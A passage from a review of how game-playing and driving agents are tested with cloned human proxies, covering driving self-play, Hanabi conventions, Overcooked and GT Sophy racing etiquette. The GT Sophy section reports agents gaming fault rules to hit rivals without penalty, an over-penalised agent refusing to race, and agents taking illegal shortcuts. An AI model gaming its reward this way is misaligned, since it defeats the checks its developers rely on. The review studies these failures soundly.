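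The researchers first cloned a policy from 30 minutes of driving by expert human drivers in Waymo's cars, split into 200 nine-second scenes. In recorded traffic, this policy reached its destination without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes. They then trained a new policy in self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination, a penalty of 1 for a collision or leaving the road, and a further penalty for departing from the cloned policy. This "spiced" self-play, as they call it, covered about 63 years of simulated driving, and the whole training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

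The new policy started from scratch, so it isn't strictly an imitation-pretrained agent. The human data influenced it only through the cloned policy, which acted as an anchor. The finished policy succeeded in 97% of scenes, so it had learned far more than the cloned policy had.

Cornelisse and colleagues compared the policy with CAT-K and with self-play without a human anchor. In their human-replay test, the policy drives one car through 10,000 scenes that it didn't train on, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. A collision counts as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front of the policy's car and the car was moving towards it.

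| | Human driving in training | Realism meta-score | At-fault collisions | All collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-K | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Self-play alone | None | 0.680 | 2.1% | 2.7% |

Spiced self-play had an at-fault rate of 0.6% when it used three hours of human driving data. More data didn't make it more realistic, and the researchers think the quality of the cloned policy limited its realism.

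The anchor also made collisions less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each at-fault crash would change the car's velocity, which is a good guide to the risk of injury. The change exceeded 15 miles per hour in 23.3% of at-fault crashes for self-play alone, compared with 2.0% for spiced self-play. That 2.0% is only about one of the spiced policy's 62 at-fault crashes, but self-play alone had about 50 crashes this severe in the same number of scenes.

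Much of the improvement came from slowing down. Agents trained by self-play alone reached their destinations in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for spiced self-play and about nine for the human drivers. People usually want to arrive on time, while an agent that values early rewards more than later ones has a reason to rush. The average gap along the route between the agent and the human driver at the same moment fell from 13.3 metres with self-play alone to 5.6 metres with spiced self-play. The sideways error also fell, from 2.4 metres to 1.3.

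#### Why the more realistic model crashed more

CAT-K scored higher on realism than the spiced policy but had more than twice its rate of at-fault collisions. This can happen because a small rise in the collision rate barely changes the score. If a car's chance of colliding rises from 0.6% to 1.6%, the collision component falls by about 0.01. Even at the doubled weight of 0.18 from 2023, this lowers the total by only about 0.002. CAT-K led by 0.03, more than 15 times as much, so a small advantage in matching everyday speeds and distances would outweigh the extra crashes.

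Driving differently from a person can also be harmless. A car that pulls away from a junction faster than the recorded driver did will score lower on speed and acceleration, but it may be perfectly safe. The spiced policy still drove more hurriedly than people did, which must have reduced its realism somewhat. CAT-K, by contrast, learned to reproduce recorded movements and had no reward for avoiding a crash. It chooses a new movement every half-second, or 16 in each eight-second rollout. If it gives a bad movement a small probability each time, it will sometimes choose one, but its histogram will hardly change.

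The two tests also differ in how many road users the agent controls. For the realism score, it controls every road user in the scene, though only some of them are scored. In the human-replay test, it controls one car among recorded drivers. CAT-K's collision rate was 6.1% when it controlled all the vehicles, compared with 4.4% among recorded drivers. The spiced policy's rate was only 0.2% among its own copies, as expected after 63 years of training with them.

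Unlike ordinary entrants to the Waymo challenge, the spiced policy received the recorded driver's final position as its destination. This information about the future probably improved its realism as well as its success rate.

The difference in at-fault collisions between CAT-K and the spiced policies nearly disappeared in harder scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues picked the 200 scenes in which the car's recorded path crossed the most paths of other road users, and ran each policy ten times in each. CAT-K's at-fault rate was 2.7%. The best-trained spiced policies had rates between 2.1% and 2.8% when their anchors came from at least 30 minutes of driving. The researchers say these policies kept the same margins over the other methods, but their at-fault collision figures don't support this for CAT-K. The figures do support it for policies trained by self-play alone, which had a rate of 4.9%.

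Realism and success rate can improve together, up to a point. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) took a policy cloned from driving in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where people drive on the other side of the road. It reached its destination 42% of the time, with a realism meta-score of 0.679. After self-play on maps of Singapore, with a penalty for departing from the Boston policy, it succeeded more than 90% of the time and its realism score rose to about 0.765. Beyond a certain point, though, improving one measure lowered the other, so the researchers kept several versions of the policy and let users choose between success and realism.

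#### Would people notice the difference?

Cornelisse and colleagues describe the spiced policy as more considerate than one trained by self-play alone. In their videos it keeps a greater distance, avoids cutting in and gives way at junctions. The measurements of speed and position fit this description, but the researchers were watching their own agents and knew which policy each one used.

A Turing-style test would be a stronger check on driving style. Passengers who can't see who or what is in control, or other drivers who meet the car at a junction, could say whether they think a person is driving. The two groups might well disagree, because a passenger feels how smoothly the car brakes, while a driver waiting to turn cares more about whether it gives way.

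Such a test wouldn't replace the collision figures. A judge who watches ten ordinary scenes from the human-replay test has an 85% chance of seeing no at-fault crash if the agent's rate is 1.6% per scene, and a 94% chance if the rate is 0.6%. Most judges could therefore compare the agents only on style, and might reasonably prefer the one that crashes more.

### What replayed drivers leave untested

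The human-replay test uses recordings of people, who don't react to the agent. If the agent stops to let another driver go first, that driver may stay still, because the real driver was waiting for the car that Waymo recorded. If the agent arrives at a junction a second early, another car may drive straight into it. The test can therefore show whether an agent avoids people who don't respond to it, but not whether people would understand what the agent was about to do or whether the agent would understand their response.

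Some crashes in the test are unavoidable for the same reason, so Cornelisse and colleagues count at-fault collisions separately. But their definition also leaves out some bad driving. If the agent cuts in sharply or brakes hard for no reason, and the recorded car behind runs into it, the agent isn't counted as at fault because the other vehicle wasn't in front. A real driver behind might have avoided the crash but would still have been frightened. The figures for all collisions include these cases, along with many in which the agent did nothing wrong. The spiced policy also had fewer collisions overall.

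There is no useful human score to compare with these rates. A simulated car that repeats the recorded driver's movements has almost no collisions, and the few it has come from rounding the movements to fixed steps. That low rate doesn't reflect the driver's skill alone, because the other people in the recording had already reacted to that driver, perhaps by braking to avoid a crash. Another human who drove through the same scene a little differently might well hit someone, because the replayed traffic wouldn't react to the difference.

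An agent can also learn to avoid replayed traffic, which never responds to it, but do worse in traffic that responds. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies directly against the recordings. In the human-replay test, these policies had an at-fault rate of 0.2% to 0.3%, lower than that of spiced self-play. The rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2% when the policies drove among copies of themselves.

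The researchers also tested their policies among vehicles that react to traffic using the Intelligent Driver Model. These vehicles follow a fixed path and only adjust their speed to whatever is ahead in their lane, so they can slow down if the agent pulls in front. They can't wave the agent through, edge forward to claim a gap or change plans when it hesitates. In the 200 hardest scenes, the best-trained spiced policies had at-fault rates of 2.2% to 3.6%, much the same as with replayed drivers.

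## Play with human partners and with stand-ins for them

Replayed drivers never respond to the car under test, but a partner in a co-operative game responds to almost everything the agent does. Each player's best move depends on what the other is about to do, so each has to work out what the other intends. If a partner misreads a move, they may ruin the next one, a risk that doesn't arise when someone only watches the game on video.

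Players often rely on conventions, shared habits that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. Agents that train together can develop conventions that no person knows. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions agents for the card game Hanabi that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that the newest card was safe to play. A copy of the agent would understand this, but a person would assume the hint was about red or yellow cards.

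A partner's mistakes also do more damage when both players share a score. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent expects its opponent to play well and picks the branch where it should get 3 points, but the opponent makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the co-operative game, the agent expects its partner to play well and picks the branch where both should get 8, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1. So an agent that has practised only with good players can beat weaker people and still be a bad teammate for them.

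Hanabi makes conventions easy to study because the players can tell each other very little. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team builds one pile per colour in rank order. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use a hint token to point out every card of one colour or one rank in the partner's hand. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that isn't next in its pile. The best possible score is 25, and some researchers give a score of zero to any team that loses all three lives.

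An agent can score almost perfectly with its own copies and badly with other partners. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), teams of learned agents from separate training runs scored only slightly more than zero. The self-play agent tested in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) averaged 23.99 with its own copy and 20.99 with agents that differed only in the random seed of their training. With people it averaged 9.2, according to a table in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021). An agent trained with Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary conventions such as giving one colour a special meaning, averaged 15.75 with people. The human averages come from a small test that used only two shuffles of the deck. Even so, the drop from 21 to 9 is a strong reason not to use other programs to predict how an agent will do with people.

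### The Overcooked study

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. Its five kitchens require different kinds of teamwork. One is so cramped that the cooks often get in each other's way, and another is divided so that neither cook can serve a soup alone.

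The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in each kitchen and dropped the games with very low scores, which left 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They split these games in half and cloned a policy from each half. One clone served as a practice partner for agents in training. The other, the human proxy, stood in for a person when the researchers tested the finished agents.

Agents trained in self-play did very well with their own copies but far worse with the proxy, with which they struggled even to match the first clone. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to cook alongside the first clone did better than both the self-play agents and the first clone.

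Sixty people, each paired with one of three agents, then played all five kitchens. The agent that had practised with the clone scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent and an agent trained within a varied population of agents. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better of the other two agents in the rest. But its lead was smaller than expected from the tests with the proxy.

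Carroll and colleagues think the lead shrank because people adapt. In the cramped kitchen, the self-play agent always carried soup out by the same route, even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to move. The proxy couldn't learn this, so testing with it made the self-play agent seem a worse partner than it was for real people.

The study is often cited in discussions of human-like teammates, but the people in it never played with a clone. Carroll and colleagues infer that the clone would have done worse than the agent that practised with it, because that agent sometimes outscored pairs of people and a clone can't usually outdo the people it copies. The result therefore supports using clones as practice partners, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an imitation-pretrained agent is itself a good partner.

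Training with a clone might also help because clones behave more erratically than self-play agents and so expose their partner to a wider variety of situations, regardless of how human-like they are. Carroll and colleagues doubt this explanation because the agent trained within a varied population should have had the same advantage and still did worse, though they don't rule it out.

### Team scores and what partners said

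In the 2021 study by Siu and colleagues, 29 people played three games of Hanabi with each of two agents, without knowing which was which. One was the Other-Play agent and the other was SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.71), although a study of this size could have missed a moderate difference.

The players strongly preferred SmartBot to Other-Play. They trusted it more, and said that they understood it better and that it understood them better. Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. One player complained about Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Another gave up on co-operating with it.

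Even people who scored well with Other-Play disliked it. All three players who reached 24 points with it stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had totalled 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, so choosing this player's partner by score alone would have picked the one they liked less.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study by the same group, with 241 people and eight agents, one of which moved at random. This time, some learned agents were among the best liked. These agents used off-belief learning, which trains players level by level. A first-level player learns to take past actions only at face value, and a player at each later level learns to interpret them as if a player one level below had taken them.

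Team score again correlated only weakly with people's ratings of teamwork (0.35, or 0.20 without the random agent). People particularly disliked agents that discarded a card they should have known was playable. Siu and colleagues estimate that increasing such discards by one percentage point of an agent's actions would lower its rating by 9 points out of 35. But the agents used for this estimate made such discards in at most about 0.5% of their actions, so it extrapolates well beyond the data.

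These studies provide little evidence about clones, because the 2025 study left out agents that imitate people (their developers had not released them) and neither agent in the 2021 study was a clone. They also lack ratings of human partners for comparison. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used a better design for this comparison, in which 94 people each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. The study was meant to develop questionnaires about co-operation, but its design would also suit testing a cloned agent.

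### Why researchers use stand-ins

Tests with people are slow. Each session of the 2021 Hanabi study took 1.5 to 2.5 hours, and the 2025 study could include only some of the available agents. People also improve with practice, so the same person can't give two agents exactly the same test. In the 2021 study, scores rose between the first three games and the last three. A proxy can play thousands of games without learning anything from them, and other researchers can repeat the test.

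Later researchers reused the *Overcooked* clones for this reason. *BCR-DRL* (2024), for example, tests its agents with the clones in three kitchens and describes the clones as able to reproduce human-level co-ordination. In those kitchens, the original clones had mostly scored about as well as average people when paired with themselves, but they scored much lower in the other two. They also got stuck so often that Carroll and colleagues made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

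Some researchers still test their agents with people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested its *Overcooked* agents with 25 people because human players adapt to their partners in ways that are hard to predict. People may also want something that the training data doesn't contain. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person tries to make tomato soup, but the agent adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. A proxy cloned from people who only cooked onion soup would not have revealed this problem.

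In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory but need one another's support, so an agent can suffer if its moves make no sense to the others. In 2022, Bakhtin, Jacob and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make clones stronger, with a penalty for departing from human play much like the one in the "spiced" self-play used for driving. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as evidence that such agents fit the conventions of their reference population better, but criticises it for relying on closed data and proprietary proxies, which make the results hard to reproduce.

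### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Dizdarević and colleagues set up their challenge so that everyone could test Hanabi agents with the same partners. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website whose regular players learn a published system of conventions. They released 3,079 of these games for entrants to train on and kept the rest private.

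The organisers used the full collection to make four proxies, two for each number of players. They first cloned a policy from the recorded games, then improved it through self-play with a penalty for departing from the clone. If c(a) and p(a) are the probabilities that the clone and the proxy give to action a in some situation, the penalty there is

D = Σ c(a) × ln[c(a) / p(a)].

The penalty D is zero if the two policies agree and large if the proxy almost never does something that the clone often does. Training minimises (1 − λ)L + λD, where L is the ordinary self-play loss and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the penalty keeps the proxy close to the clone.

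Self-play made the proxies much more reliable. The two-player clones had scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves, while the finished proxies did so in 0.1% or less. But the proxies were slightly worse at predicting people. Their most likely action matched the human one 63% of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points below the clones they started from.

An entrant registers in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games with the proxies. The games run through an online service that hides the proxies' code and training data. This makes it hard to tune an agent to the proxies' quirks. In a separate, optional test, the agent sees the moments before each human action in unpublished games and assigns a probability to every action the person might take. Its loss is the −log penalty used in behavioural cloning, averaged over the actions people took.

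The two tests give very different rankings. The table shows some of the two-player results.

| Agent | Average score with proxies | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Agent trained alongside a clone | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Clone improved by penalised self-play | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Self-play alone | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0.86 |
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 0.54 |

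Apart from the proxies, the plain clone was the best at predicting people's moves, but it was the worst at playing with the proxies. It had learned from only the 1,858 two-player games in the public set, and its median score was zero. An agent can evidently predict most of a person's moves and still do badly in the game because of the ones it gets wrong. The highest-scoring entrant used no human data.

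The prediction loss also has a weakness, because it heavily penalizes an agent that is confident and wrong. An agent would get a loss of 10.82 if it gave every human action a probability of about 0.00002. Training an agent only to score well doesn't encourage it to spread its probability over other sensible moves, so a very high loss doesn't mean that it rarely chooses what a person would.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked the proxies by pairing them with the original clones, testing how well they predicted human actions, and comparing two behavioural statistics with those from the human games. For example, the proxies gave hints in 45% and 48% of the turns when they could, compared with 47% for people. The researchers did not test the proxies in play with people, which they describe as the ultimate validation and leave for later work.

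### Measuring conventions

A more detailed check needs a way to tell when players are using conventions. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, compare how often plays fail with how often they should fail if hints mean only what they literally say. For N plays, the convention gap is

gap = (1/N) × Σ pᵢ − (1/N) × Σ yᵢ,

where pᵢ is the literal probability that play i fails, and yᵢ is 1 if it does fail and 0 if it succeeds. A positive gap means that the plays failed less often than their literal risk predicted.

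In an example from the same paper, hints have told a player that a card is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile has reached 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. The player counts the copies that could still be in their own hand or the deck:

- one each of red 2, red 3, red 4 and red 5
- one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5, but no blue 3s.

The player has learned nothing from hints about the other cards in the hand, so all eight copies are equally likely. Three would fit and five would not, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. A successful play contributes 62.5 percentage points to the average, and a failed one contributes 62.5 − 100 = −37.5. Over many such plays, a player with no further information would succeed three times in eight and average zero. If players in this position fail only 10% of the time, the gap is +52.5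 points, and they must be getting information from somewhere else.

The extra information can come from the partner's choice of hint. Suppose that every pile stands at 1 and a partner points out a 3 in the player's hand. No 3 can be played yet, so the hint seems pointless unless the player also holds a 2. A pair might agree that the player should then play their newest unhinted card, expecting it to be that 2, even though the literal hint gives almost no information about that card. Hanabi players call this kind of indirect hint a finesse.

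Experienced human pairs on hanab.live made plays with an average literal failure probability of 31.4%, but only 5.3% of those plays failed, a gap of +26.2 percentage points. To check the method, Fukushima and colleagues simulated partners whose choices carried no extra information, and the gap over about two million plays was −0.01 percentage points.

A positive gap can arise even when the players don't share a convention. A partner who prefers to hint playable cards also makes hinted cards safer than they literally appear, and a simple program that played hinted cards had a gap of +15.5 points with such a partner. The gap also doesn't measure skill, since the highest level of off-belief learning, level 5, had a smaller gap than people but a much higher average score.

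The gap also depends on the partner. In an older set of games between people and three kinds of AI, the gap was +24.1 points when people played with an agent that gave and interpreted hints by reasoning about intentions. It was +6.2 when they played with an agent that only gave informative hints and played safe cards. The difference persisted when Fukushima and colleagues compared games that the same people played with both agents.

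### What a clone of human players lost

In October 2026, Makoto Fukushima and Tim Puphal used the convention gap to test behavioural cloning in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*. They trained a clone on 1,700 of the challenge's public two-player games and measured its gap separately for different situations. Before training, they registered a prediction that the clone would keep the common conventions but lose the rarer ones that distinguish people from artificial players.

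The clone was too unreliable to play with a copy of itself, and the pair scored zero in every game. Fukushima and Puphal therefore paired it with a level-5 off-belief agent for 500 games and counted only the clone's plays. The table compares the clone's gaps with those of human pairs, in percentage points.

| Situation | People | Clone of people |
|---|---|---|
| Newest card, just after a colour hint about it | +51 to +52 | +59.9 |
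| Card played after a colour hint about another card | +61.3 | −5.7 |
| Card played after a rank hint about another card | +41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, with no hint about it | +48.8 | −32.0 |
| Older card, with no hint about it | +43.2 | −17.6 |

The clone had learned the most common convention, that a colour hint usually means "play this card", but apparently not how to use indirect hints. When people played an unhinted card after a colour hint about another card, the literal risk of failure was 69.6%, but they failed only 5.7% of the time. The clone also played unhinted cards, but when it played the newest one it failed 95.5% of the time, far worse than the literal risk. It seems to have copied playing unhinted cards without learning when people do it.

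#### The control

A bad result could just mean the network or the training method was unsuitable. To check this, Fukushima and Puphal cloned the level-5 agent with the same network, settings and amount of data. With the same partner, this second clone's gaps had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the level-5 agent. Its overall fidelity also rose with more data. When it played with a copy of itself, the correlation rose from 0.84 with 1,858 games of training data to 0.92 with 5,000 and 0.97 with 20,000.

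The control shows that cloning can reproduce a pattern of conventions from this amount of data, but it is less informative about rare conventions. The level-5 agent hardly ever responds to indirect hints, so its clone had little chance to lose that convention. The agent sometimes plays its newest card without a hint, with a gap of +23.5 points. The clone's gap was only +2.6 points, with a 95% interval from −11.2 to +16.7, so the control clone may also have lost much of a rare habit, although its overall correlation was high.

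Rarity is therefore a likely explanation for what the human clone lost. In the challenge's public games, only 1.1% of plays are of the newest card without a hint. At about 24 plays a game, 1,700 games contain only around 450 examples, spread over many different positions.

#### The partner changed too

The people in the table played with other people, while the clone played with a level-5 agent that seldom uses indirect hints. If that agent gives a hint about one card without implying anything about the others, a player who reads the hint as a finesse will probably play the wrong card, and a skilled person could make the same mistake.

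Fukushima and colleagues have some evidence that the partner matters. On unhinted cards, the gap was +46.2 points for people with human partners but −12.2 for people with AI partners. A negative gap makes sense if the AI usually hints playable cards, because the cards it doesn't hint are then less likely to be playable. Their study used different people and different AIs, so we can't tell from it how hanab.live players would do with a level-5 agent. But it suggests that part of the drop from +48.8 to −32.0 came from the change of partner.

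Fukushima and Puphal argue that the partner can't explain the whole drop, since the control clone had the same partner and scored +2.6. Their argument is reasonable for players with the control clone's habits, but less convincing for players who expect finesses, because the control clone had learned from an agent that doesn't use them. The best comparison would have hanab.live players play with the level-5 agent, or the human clone play with people.

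Fukushima and Puphal also tested only plain cloning on a small set of games. They did not test the challenge's own proxies, which learned from about 60 times as many two-player games and then improved through self-play. Since fidelity rose with data, those proxies may well have kept conventions that the small clone lost. But self-play won't reliably restore any conventions they missed, because its penalty keeps the proxies close to the clone they started from rather than to people.

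### What a pass against a proxy is worth

A developer who certifies an agent because it scores well with a proxy has good evidence that the agent can work with that proxy. The score is evidence about people only if the proxy responds as people do in the situations that affect the result. If the proxy never uses finesses, an agent that doesn't understand them loses no points in the test, but it may later throw away the card that a human partner wanted it to play. If the proxy misreads finesses, an agent that uses them correctly will lose points, and its developer may train it to stop using them.

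Rare conventions can still affect many games. In the challenge's public data, about 1.9% of plays come straight after a hint about a different card. If these plays were spread independently across games of 24 plays each, about 37% of games would contain at least one. Losing one life may not matter much, but losing the third ends the game.

An average score may not reveal that a convention is missing. Fukushima and Puphal took pairs of level-5 agents and blocked the group of plays that contributed most to their convention gap. The average score fell by only 0.39 points out of 25, and blocking equally many plays at random lowered it by 0.27. The agents often made the blocked play a turn later. Blocking eight groups together lowered the score by 1.84 points, more than twice the sum of the eight separate losses. Two copies of an agent can work around a missing convention by delaying a play, but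 a person who expects a finesse might not.

An agent can also fit one proxy too closely. In the *Overcooked* study, a planning agent did well with the proxy when it had an exact model of that proxy. When it used the other clone as its model, it got stuck in loops with the proxy, even though both clones came from the same recordings. Hiding the proxies, as the challenge does, makes it harder to fit an agent to them on purpose. Hiding them doesn't help if the agent and the proxy share a mistake because both learned from similar data.

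Even a proxy that accurately imitates how people play at first may not behave as they do after an hour with a strange partner. The challenge's proxies can respond to earlier moves in the same game, but unlike people, they don't learn from one game to the next. An awkward agent can therefore do better with people than with a proxy. People can also lose patience and stop trying, as one of Other-Play's partners did, which isn't reflected in the challenge's score.

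The certificate should also specify its reference population. The challenge's proxies learned from people who had studied a particular system of conventions, so a high score with them is little evidence of how well an agent would play with a family new to Hanabi. The same problem arises when a driving agent passes a test with simulated drivers cloned from drivers in one city, if flashing headlights means something different elsewhere.

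A developer could make the certificate more credible by measuring the proxy's convention gap in each situation, including rare ones, and comparing it with people's gap with the same partners. Few games allow such an exact calculation of literal risk, and driving doesn't. Where that calculation isn't possible, the most direct way to check whether the result obtained with the proxy holds is to run a sample of sessions with real people, which should include partners who try the less common conventions.

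## Judging sportsmanship and etiquette

Players use conventions to understand what an action means, but people also care whether the action is fair. A racing driver may understand that a rival intends to push past on the inside of a corner and still object. An agent could move like a person and match human lap times, yet shove a rival off the track once in every fifty corners. A collision count would include those shoves but wouldn't show which were unfair.

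The rules of etiquette are partly unwritten, and they depend on who was at fault and what else was happening. In motor racing, experienced officials called stewards review incidents and decide which drivers, if any, deserve a penalty. One well-documented attempt to satisfy stewards is Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), an agent that Sony AI built to race against people in the PlayStation game *Gran Turismo Sport*.

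GT Sophy learned by reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026). Its history therefore shows how people judge an agent's etiquette, but not what etiquette imitation would produce.

### What stewards consider

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) explains that small, unintentional contacts between cars are common and acceptable. Stewards consider the context, including what the contact does to the cars immediately afterwards. A nudge that might have no effect on a straight can make a driver lose control at the entrance to a corner. If the stewards give a penalty, the game forces the offender to slow to 100 kilometres per hour in certain parts of the track.

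A person entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second too early, and a car following closely may hit them. The driver behind gets the penalty, even though the person ahead made the mistake. Good etiquette therefore includes leaving room for other people's mistakes. An agent is unlikely to learn this by racing only against copies of itself, because the copies brake when it would.

When Wurman and colleagues submitted their paper to *Nature*, a reviewer asked what "unsportsmanlike" precisely meant and suggested that etiquette amounted to a ban on certain collisions. They replied, in Nature's *Peer Review File*, that the word has no precise definition and that which kinds of collision are acceptable depends on context. They had relied on rough measurements and on the impressions of very good drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer.

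### How GT Sophy failed its first test

Just over a week before GT Sophy's first public race in July 2021, its developers tested it against some of Polyphony Digital's best drivers. The agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way, and blocked too aggressively when opponents tried to pass. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the feedback was that such agents would be thrown out of the real event.

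Earlier versions had the opposite problem: they were sometimes too cautious, braking near opponents or giving way when one approached. Their reward function, the formula that scores an agent's behaviour during training, penalised every collision, whoever caused it. To demonstrate the effect, the researchers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. Instead of racing, it pulled off to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove round alone.

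The researchers then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. The game recorded when cars touched, but not who was to blame. There were too few labelled collisions to train a classifier to assign blame, so the researchers wrote rules by hand, drawing on the data they had and on conversations with stewards.

Every version of these rules for assigning fault had loopholes, and the agent learned to hit opponents in ways that didn't count as its fault. When Wurman and colleagues tried to model blame more accurately, they found that the agents became much too aggressive. Any such rule will be wrong about some collisions, and an agent trained with reinforcement learning is good at finding the ones that go unpunished.

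#### The three penalties

In the remaining week, the team switched to a reward function with up to three collision penalties. Let cᵢ be 1 if the agent is touching car i and 0 otherwise, and let fᵢ be 1 if car i is in front of the agent and 0 otherwise. If v and vᵢ are the two cars' velocities, then before weighting, the penalties are:

- any collision: 1 if cᵢ = 1 for at least one car, whoever is at fault
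- rear-end collision: Σ cᵢ fᵢ ‖v − vᵢ‖², so that running into a car at a relative speed of 10 metres per second costs 25 times as much as doing so at 2
- unsporting collision: 1 if the agent rear-ends or sideswipes someone on a straight, or is in a collision on a curve that didn't start with an opponent hitting it from behind.

Training used the unsporting penalty only on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the very fast track used for the Le Mans 24-hour race. The agent's total penalty was a weighted sum of the terms.

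The any-collision penalty closed the loopholes by penalizing all contact. This was unfair to the agent, which lost points even when an opponent hit it, but the penalty was too small to deter it from racing. The other two penalties took off more points for collisions that stewards would probably punish. When the researchers later removed parts of the collision penalties as an experiment, the agents became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

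The agent's manners depended on its training opponents as well as its reward function. Sony AI trained agents from scratch against three groups of opponents. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they later raced against GT Sophy. Those trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and became uncompetitive. Agents trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved agents had the best results for both collisions and competitiveness.

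People also decided which agents raced. The team saved many versions during training and used automatic tests to narrow them down. A committee then reviewed the scores and watched videos, and Polyphony Digital's test drivers raced against the finalists. The public races therefore tested agents that people had already picked for good behaviour.

### The stewards' tally

In the July races, four copies of GT Sophy competed against four of the world's best *Gran Turismo* drivers. The agents received two collision infractions and one warning, and the human drivers received one infraction. The human drivers won on points, 86 to 70.

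The agents won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. The race at Sarthe had the most incidents. The agents received two penalties for excessive contact there, and the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings.

These numbers are too small to show whether the agents drove less fairly than the people. If both teams had been equally likely to commit each of the three infractions in July, the agents would have committed at least two of them half the time. Adding the penalties from Sarthe in October brings the total to four for the agents and two for the people. The agents would get at least four of the six by chance about a third of the time.

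The penalty count also depends on how often the cars were close together. In October, the human drivers couldn't catch GT Sophy once it had a small lead, which left fewer chances for collisions. Penalties per attempted pass, or per corner with two cars side by side, would be a fairer comparison than penalties per race.

The tally doesn't include excessive courtesy. The researchers told *Nature*'s reviewers that the July agents were still timid around other cars, and that one had slowed down and moved over at Sarthe to let an opponent past. No steward would penalise that, but an opponent who noticed it could take advantage.

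### Contact time as a substitute for stewards

Later *Gran Turismo* studies measured contact instead of asking stewards for rulings. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that sees the track through a forward-facing camera view. It started last against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. They measured sportsmanship as the total time the agent's car spent touching others, regardless of fault.

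For each training run, Lee and colleagues chose the saved version of the agent that won by the largest margin, provided that it had less contact time than a human champion's worst trial. The champion had driven only three trials on each track. This standard is lenient, because an agent can pass with nearly as much contact in every race as the champion had in one. At Sarthe, the chosen agent had more contact overall than the champion. Lee and colleagues suggest that randomness in the first corner, where most collisions happen, caused this.

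Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write reward functions from a short instruction to win while showing good sportsmanship. They added a second measure, time spent off the course, because some agents took illegal shortcuts. They then trained five GT Sophy agents and used the highest value of each measure among the five as its limit. An agent that exceeded either limit counted as finishing last.

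All ten training runs passed when a person gave feedback between rounds of reward design, but only three did when a language model gave the feedback. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their limits favour GT Sophy, which passes by definition. They also kept only the middle half of each agent's races, ranked by performance. If an agent ruined one race in ten by crashing into people, all of those races could be left out.

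#### Equal contact, opposite fault

Suppose drivers A and B reach a corner side by side. A brakes too late, slides into B and pushes B onto the grass. The cars touch for 0.4 seconds, and B needs three seconds to get back on the track.

| | Contact time | Time off the course | Likely ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 0.4 s | 0 s | Penalty |
| Driver B | 0.4 s | 3 s | None |

Contact time can't distinguish these drivers, because contact between two cars lasts equally long for both. Time off the course makes the victim, B, look worse. If the limits were 0.5 seconds of contact and two seconds off the course, A would pass and B would be disqualified.

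Contact time is more useful for comparing agents that race separately against the same opponents, because a careless agent will usually touch more cars than a careful one. But a long, harmless rub along a straight still scores worse than a brief tap that spins another car around. Contact time also doesn't capture unfair driving without contact, such as swerving in front of a faster car and forcing it to brake.

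### Writing the rules into a planner

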